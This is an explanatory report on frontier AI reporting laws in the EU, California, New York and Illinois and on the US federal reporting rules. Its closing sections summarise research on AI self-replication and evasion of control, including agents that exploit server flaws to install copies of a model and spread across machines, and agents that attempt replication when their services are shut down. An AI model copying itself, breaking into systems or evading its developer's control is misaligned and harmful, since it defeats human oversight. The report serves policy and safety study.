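# What frontier AI developers must report about safety: self-replication, weapons of mass destruction and security

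## What a reporting duty is and which developers it covers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier AI reporting duty legally requires a company that builds one to tell a government or the public about the model's dangers and how the company manages them. The European Union's AI Act has imposed such duties on developers since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence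 Safety Measures Act* (2026).

All of these laws respond to the fact that developers know far more about their models than governments do. Developers train and test the models, use them in-house and watch what customers do with them, while officials mostly see what the companies choose to publish. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks, a phrase the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated in its analysis of an earlier bill. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the gaps. California's legislators drew on that report. In the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA, an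 online archive of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

Governments need three kinds of information about a frontier model. The first is what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a network unaided or coach a novice towards making a biological weapon. The second is what safeguards exist, from filters on the model's answers to protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it). The third is what has gone wrong, such as a theft of weights or a model escaping its developer's control. Governments need all three together because how worrying a dangerous ability is depends on who can use it, and incidents give officials some check on whether the developer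 described the model's abilities and safeguards accurately.

### Reporting is not the same as restricting

A company can meet a reporting duty in full and still release a dangerous model, because the duty does not by itself forbid anything. A limit on what may be built, by contrast, stops a company from training or releasing certain models, or allows it to do so only under conditions. Most of the instruments that governments have adopted require reports, and few impose limits.

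California tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the successor bill, *SB 53* (2025), sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

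A reporting duty can also restrict what a developer does. Under SB 53, a developer with large revenues must comply with the safety framework it publishes. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). But the company writes the framework itself and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

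New York's law in effect requires large developers to register, but they can register without showing that their models are safe. Under the amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons.

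The EU comes closest to setting a real limit on developers. Developers there must reduce serious risks as well as report them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand further safeguards or have a model recalled from the market, as set out in its guidelines on the Act (European Commission, 2025). But a developer does not need a licence before it starts training.

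### Counting operations

Before anyone has tested a model, the law has to establish whether its developer must report. Legislators have mostly based this on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise, and is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, a figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been rescinded.

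For many large language models anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the total. The European Commission gives the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Models that switch on only some of their parameters at a time need a different count.

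Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half of the US state threshold. A model of this size puts its developer in the EU's top tier but does not, on its own, trigger any duties in California. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, here roughly 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, and any figure in that range gives the same result.

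Developers may also estimate computation from their hardware records. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half of peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations, far below either threshold.

Both the US state laws and the EU rules count compute used for later fine-tuning. The state laws add the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The 405-billion-parameter model would therefore cross the US threshold if its developer spent a further 6.2 × 10^25 operations on it, more than one and a half times the original run. The EU count is broader because it also includes the compute used to generate training data with a model, if the developer keeps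 that data private. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to produce all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the compute used to train a "parent" model whose abilities it then distilled into a smaller one.

In the EU, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the example above, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which very few fine-tuning projects approach. The US state laws have no such fraction. They cover a person who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold to train a model, which seems to exclude anyone who makes modest changes to another firm's model. Companies that only use, host or build applications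 on others' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

Many more models exceed the lower threshold than the higher one, which is ten times as large. CSIS cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from outside. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since Epoch can count only models for which it has an estimate.

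### The revenue test

California, New York and Illinois also apply a revenue threshold. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must provide substantial documents such as a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

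The revenue threshold is meant to spare companies that could not easily bear the cost, and the legislature raised it well above the $100 million in an earlier version of SB 53. But because revenue measures sales, a start-up with billions in investors' money and few customers could train a model as powerful as any on the market and stay in the lighter tier until its revenue reached the threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act has no revenue test, so a developer's size doesn't affect whether its model falls into the top class.

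### Which risks count

The US states take a different approach from the EU in specifying which dangers a covered company must assess and write about.

The state laws define "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm and the type of event together. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must stand to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

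- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators also made exceptions for information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

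Each of these conditions excludes some harmful incidents. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network is providing human oversight, so on a plain reading the second item doesn't cover the attack, no matter how many patients die. Ten thousand small frauds by an unsupervised model might together do $1 billion of damage without any single incident reaching the threshold.

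The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, by reference to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which gives compliance teams very little guidance. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI provides the detail. It is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

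The two lists overlap heavily, but there are real differences. The Code covers cyber attacks in which a model helps a human hacker, as well as those it carries out alone. It also covers harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort what people believe or do on a large scale, which the state definitions omit. The Code sets no threshold of deaths or dollars for any of its four risks. The American thresholds are less exact than they look, because a developer must judge in advance whether a hypothetical incident would kill 40 people or 60, and no test result can settle that.

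### Is compute a good way to choose?

Many people think training compute is not a good test of which developers to cover. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Compute measures what goes into a model, but better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, and distillation gives a smaller model much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the operations. The thresholds also exclude the computing power a model uses to answer a question, although models often do better when they work on a problem for longer.

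An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The think tank CSIS attributes this clause to alarm over R1, the cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Legislators later removed the clause. CSIS says they probably saw that the next small, powerful model might come from a technique other than distillation and so not be covered.

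Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept these criticisms. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A company can work out its training compute before it starts, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model and considerable expert judgement. Making the duty to report depend on a model's dangerous abilities would also be somewhat circular, because the report is how the government was going to learn about them. And misclassifying a model does less harm here than it would under a ban. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork, and in the EU it can argue that the model should not be in the top class when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line.

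That works well for harmless models above the threshold. Dangerous models below it are harder to deal with, and the EU is much better placed to do so than the American states. The Commission can put a model into the top class whatever its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California considered letting its attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but dropped the idea before passage. The law now provides only for an annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that dealing with them may take another law.

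## The first US questionnaire, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the source of the state laws' 10^26 threshold. Its Section 4.2 created the first federal reporting duty for frontier developers. A president needs a statute to place duties on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents steer industry towards national defence. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring these reports.

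The duty covered "dual-use foundation models". The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. To qualify, a model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use CBRN weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that refuses dangerous requests still counts, because the definition disregards safeguards.

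Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

Companies that were developing such a model, or had shown an intent to, had to report on:

- their current and planned training, including the physical and digital protections that kept the training process safe from "sophisticated threats";
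- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or weaknesses), and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they had never trained a model on it.

### Four temporary test topics

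Biden wanted the red-team results to follow official guidance. He told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write it within 270 days, which meant by late July 2024. A fallback clause covered the time until then. It begins "Prior to the development of guidance on red-team testing standards by NIST" and required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on four topics:

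- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them;
- using software or tools to influence "real or virtual events";
- whether a model could replicate itself or spread.

The list therefore applied only until NIST wrote its guidance. After that, companies would report on whatever tests the guidance recommended, and section 4.2 did not require NIST to keep any of the four topics.

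The topics only partly match the order's definition of a dangerous model. The list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the deception of human overseers, all of which are in the definition, and adds self-replication, which is not. The order defines 33 terms, but not "self-replication" or "virtual event". The third topic is the vaguest because, read literally, it covers almost anything a model does with a tool, from sending an email to switching off a pump. Its wording resembles the statutory definition of AI, which refers to decisions "influencing real or virtual environments".

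A larger gap was that the clause applied only to tests a company had already chosen to run. A developer that had never tested whether its model could copy itself was not required to do so, and had nothing to report on the subject.

### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, could already require companies to answer surveys about industries that matter to defence. It sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model" and provide the safety data, according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, a news report from that month.

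Section 4.2 required companies to describe their tests but did not define a passing result. CDO Magazine pointed out at the time that there was no common standard to use either, because NIST had not yet written one. The White House described the survey in more ambitious terms. Its special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar", in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade outlet.

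In autumn 2024, the US Department of Commerce reported in a press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, that developers had notified it of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. It did not name the companies or give any results.

### From one survey to a quarterly duty

A single survey goes out of date quickly, so BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 that would have made the reporting permanent. The rule would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

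A company would have had to report if it was carrying out either of two activities or planned to within six months. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS did not say whether a company had to add together successive runs on the same model, as the later state laws require. Models trained on biological data had a lower threshold, and BIS left them to a separate survey.

The other trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second in typical training arithmetic, so this meant roughly 100,000 of them. The two triggers fit together, because such a cluster could complete a reportable training run in under a month:

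10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days at full speed and 23 days at half speed.

The order's interim definition of a cluster set the link speed at 100 gigabits and required all the machines to be in one data centre. BIS had changed that definition and removed the single-site condition, so a company apparently could not have avoided the new version by spreading its chips over neighbouring buildings with fast connections.

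A company would have started by emailing BIS a notice on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. The notice would only have had to identify the activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct any notice or answer that BIS found incomplete. It would have had seven days to clarify an answer, though it could have asked for more time. A company with no further activity to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

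Suppose the rule had taken effect and a company planned one large training run from June to early September 2025. BIS set itself no deadline for sending questions, so the dates below for its steps are assumptions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company gives notice of everything planned up to 15 October, including the run |
| 22 April | BIS sends its questions |
| 22 May | Answers due (30 days) |
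| 29 May | BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete |
| 12 June | Corrected answers due (14 days) |
| 16 June | BIS asks for clarification |
| 23 June | Clarification due (7 days) |
| 15 July | Second notice, because training is under way; new questions follow |
| 15 October | Third notice, covering the quarter in which the run ended |
| 15 January 2026 | First confirmation of nothing to report |
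| 15 July 2027 | Seventh and last confirmation |

A training run of about three months would have required the company to report for 27 months, and a new run would have restarted the count. The table includes the third notice because BIS explained in the preamble, where an agency gives its reasons for a rule, that reports would cover the past quarter as well as the next six months. The wording of the regulation is less clear on this.

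The rule's reporting dates were also only loosely tied to a model's release. The first answers, due in May, could not include the model's test results because the model did not yet exist. If the company finished training in early September and released the model two weeks later, the questions sent after its October notice might be the first to cover the final test results, and the answers would be due in mid-November at the earliest. The rule did not require companies to report before release, although Buchanan had said the government wanted them to.

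BIS expected the reporting burden to be small. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on their reports. Split among 15 companies, that is roughly 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time.

BIS would have kept the answers secret. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish information collected this way unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. Companies could therefore have told BIS about weaknesses they would never publish, but outside researchers could not have checked the answers. The penalty for refusing to answer was light. The maximum fine under the Act is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

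### Questions without a standard

BIS wrote in the proposed rule's preamble that the government needed red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication. But a preamble does not bind companies, and these four topics are missing from the regulatory text, section 702.7. That section required BIS to ask about training, the weights, the protection of both, the results of "relevant" red-team testing, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have asked about all four topics, but a later administration could have dropped them without amending the rule.

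The regulatory text also left out the order's reference to NIST guidance. It defined red-teaming in general terms, so companies would have had to report "relevant" tests without an official method or a fixed list of dangers to tell them which tests were relevant. Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden noted in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* that the definition of a dual-use model was similarly loose. BIS gave examples of a "serious risk" but did not otherwise define one.

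In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information vital for ensuring that models meet "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The rule set no such standards, so a company could have reported that its model gave novices substantial help with biological weapons and still complied. Egan and colleagues thought the answers might inform future export controls on AI models.

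### Comments for and against

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024. Supporters mostly wanted the rule to go further, because they doubted that companies' own summaries would be reliable. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Chaudhry asked BIS to collect raw test data as well as averages, because an average can hide the one run in a hundred in which a model gives dangerous help, and with biological weapons a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Chaudhry also wanted anonymised profiles of the testers, since a model may look harmless when the people testing it know little biology.

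Dangerous abilities can also emerge between quarterly notices. Chaudhry proposed that companies report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it, while Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, proposed five days for major improvements with imminent security implications. Both asked for a protected or anonymous channel for employees to contact BIS directly. The think tank IAPS made a similar request for staff and third parties in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Palisade also wanted officials to interview employees every quarter and companies to forecast when dangerous abilities would arrive.

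These proposals addressed a real weakness, since the rule gave BIS no source of information about a model except its developer. They would also have made the rule much more expensive, because BIS would have needed staff with the expertise to read raw data from thousands of test conversations.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the reports would deter innovation, put proprietary information at risk and continue indefinitely. The last point is fair for a leading developer, which would always have another large run planned, though a company that stopped planning such runs could have stopped reporting after seven quarters. BIS's estimate of 333 hours per company makes the claim about innovation less plausible, unless that estimate was far too low. But the group's main objection was to the law that Biden had used.

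### The argument over the Defense Production Act

The foundation had been pursuing this point for a year. On the day BIS issued its survey, the foundation sued for government records on why Biden had invoked emergency powers to regulate AI (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024).

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, set out the legal case in detail. Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and presidents have mostly used it for physical goods such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines. Mehra argued that collecting information about AI models had no connection to production or stockpiling, and that Biden was responding to speculative future threats and to social harms such as fraud and discrimination. However, the reporting provisions of section 4.2 refer to national defence and critical infrastructure,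 not to those social harms. Mehra conceded that one clause of the Act plausibly supported the disclosure requirements. It entitles the president to obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including for studies of what American industry can do for the national defence.

BIS based its justification on that clause. In the preamble, it argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software would soon depend on frontier models, so the government had to know how many companies could build them, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. Finally, it justified asking about dangerous abilities by arguing that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who use the models as weapons. That connection is easy to see for software vulnerabilities, but self-replication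 is much harder to fit into a study of industrial capacity, and a permanent quarterly duty looks less like a "study" than the one-off survey did. Still, the clause is broad, and Biden used only the Act's power to gather information, not the much stronger power in its Title I to make companies accept and prioritise government orders.

The second Trump administration has threatened to use that stronger power. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Act if the company kept refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged that Hegseth most likely meant Title I. Rozenshtein called Title I far more coercive than the reporting requirements that Republicans had denounced as "overreach", and added that Biden's order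 makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

### Revocation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. BIS never finalized the rule, but does not seem to have formally withdrawn it either. In early 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* (2024), a log of federal rulemaking, still showed only the original proposal.

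The revocation left the Defense Production Act itself in place. Most of the Act's powers, including the power to gather information, were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Trump administration was still invoking the Act in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. If the power to gather information also remains in force, a president could order another survey of AI developers without a new AI law from Congress. Trump has so far preferred a voluntary approach, and his June 2026 order invites companies to let the government examine new models before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

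## Reporting whether a model can copy itself

President Biden's 2023 order asked for test results on self-replication but did not define the term, and researchers have since used it in different ways. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system creating, without human help, a running, separate copy with the same functions on a device it has access to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses the term only for models that copy themselves without being explicitly prompted to. A developer whose model copies itself only when a tester asks could therefore truthfully report that the model self-replicates under the first definition but not under the second.

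*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), separates capability (whether a model can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). Researchers have mostly measured capability.

### What a model would need

To spread beyond its developer's control, a model would need a copy of its own weights and computers powerful enough to run them, which it would need either money to rent or the skill to break into. It would then have to install itself, along with the software that lets it issue commands, and keep running after somebody noticed. Getting the weights is a serious obstacle for a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because the developer guards them, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

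The largest models run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. Developers can't do this once copies are running in places they don't know about, as *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) explains. People would have to find and disable every copy. An incident report would come too late for the developer to simply switch the model off. A test result reported before release gives a government time to ask about security, or to question a plan to publish the weights, which nobody can take back.

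### RepliBench and the Fudan studies

The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench (2025), has 20 families of tasks covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task a model must pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues. The score is a "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

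pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts scores 52%. That is a reasonable way to measure a danger where one success may be enough, but it can make an unreliable model look competent.

The UK AI Security Institute has also tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The institute cautioned that its tasks are simplified and that passing them does not guarantee success in a real setting. Air and colleagues add that RepliBench scores the stages separately, so no model had to complete them all in one run.

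Two studies at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two systems, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves. Pan and colleagues then tested 32 systems, giving each one ten attempts. The system had to transfer its files to a target machine, install what was missing and start a copy that answered queries. Eleven succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

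This seemed to contradict results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on component tasks and found that they could complete only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues complained that the companies had not released enough detail about their agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, for anyone to reproduce the tests. But the Fudan task left out a hard part of real replication because, as Air and colleagues point out, the agent had access to the target from the start. The sample was also small, and seven successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

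### Results from 2026

Palisade's May 2026 study, by Air and colleagues, tested breaking in and copying together in a single run. The agent had to find a flaw in a prepared web server, obtain login details and install a working model there, with no human help after the first instruction. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

| Model | Released | Successes, excluding refusals | Refusals |
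|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

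The Claude and GPT models installed a larger Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights. In a separate trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, breaking into each in turn. It runs on a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

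The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of a company's usual defences, and the agent had the target's address. Air and colleagues did not test whether the agent could find vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which they think is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would also create a lot of suspicious traffic. That is a good argument for an ordinary office network, but a weaker one for cloud and AI companies, where people routinely move files of that size.

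In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers considered much cheaper targets in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They warned that small models may be months away from being able to spread across household devices. In one experiment, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. In another experiment, a model had to spread through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

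Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". His reasons, as Nolan reports them, were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines needed no login. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged the missing login and called their result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The model directing the copying also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. One model ran on the TV boxes and a much larger one spread between unprotected machines, but no model did both. The warning about household devices therefore depends on Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their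 historical rate.

Publicly available models can now complete the whole process against weak targets. None of these experiments required a model to find its own targets on the open internet, cover its own costs and stay hidden from people trying to remove it. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they were weak at the later steps. That judgement covered models released up to October 2025 and needs updating because Opus 4.6 is much better than earlier models at installing a copy.

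### Whether models try

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, no model attempted to replicate spontaneously. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave more than 20 agents realistic work and argued that a high success rate at replication is not the same as a high risk of it. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models in that study attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down services that the agent has deployed.

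These findings conflict less than they seem to. An agent tasked with keeping a service available has an ordinary reason to start extra copies of itself, and may do so without trying to escape. Regulators worry about an agent that keeps copying itself after it reaches a limit or is told to stop. A developer that reports only how often its model "attempted self-replication" leaves out whether the model continued past that point.

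### How the rules cover it

A recital in the preamble to the EU AI Act mentions models making copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice treats self-replication as part of loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories must assess. The Code also requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, as described in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A signatory could define such tiers for replication, for example by using the levels of replication and persistence in the benchmark *SOCK* (2025). But each signatory sets its own tiers, so two companies could draw different conclusions from the same test result.

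California, New York and Illinois cover self-replication only indirectly, through the part of "catastrophic risk" that concerns a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model that copied itself onto a thousand servers and sat idle would have evaded control, but a developer could argue that it posed no catastrophic risk because it fell short of the laws' threshold of casualties or damage. The wording also fits poorly when a criminal releases a worm on purpose, since the model may be doing what its user wants and, if its weights were open, its developer no longer controls it.

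The compute thresholds are a bigger problem, because small models are the easiest to copy and hide. By the formula for dense models, a model with 27 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold only if its developer trains it on about 62 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 27 × 10^9) ≈ 6.2 × 10^13.

That is four times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and reaching the US state threshold would take ten times more still. Qwen3.6-27B is therefore probably outside the US laws and may well be outside the EU's top class. Reports on frontier models can still give some warning about small ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so a closed model's abilities this year are a rough guide to those of the models anyone may be able to download next year.

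### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Developers' safety frameworks define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Several early frameworks treated self-replication as such a threshold. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's first framework counted "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since downgraded self-replication. The table combines METR's December 2025 comparison with what Air and colleagues report about the changes at these two companies.

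| Developer | Self-replication | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At first a trigger for stricter safeguards; a "checkpoint" from 2024; dropped from those thresholds in 2026 | Covered in the 2025 policy |
| OpenAI | Moved to a research category in 2025, so it no longer holds up a release | Covered as "AI self-improvement" |
| Google DeepMind | No separate category; the framework covers misalignment | Covered |
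| Microsoft | No separate category; the framework covers advanced autonomy | Covered under advanced autonomy |
| Magic | Separate category | Covered |
| Amazon | Not listed | Covered |
| Naver, xAI | No separate category; the frameworks cover loss of control | Not listed |
| Meta | Not listed | Not listed |

A developer that tests only whether a model can automate AI research could miss one that can copy itself but can't do research. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three continents, but that result is no evidence that it could run a research programme. The case for tracking research ability instead is that a model that could do the work of AI researchers could very probably also install software on a server, and it might speed up the arrival of every other danger.

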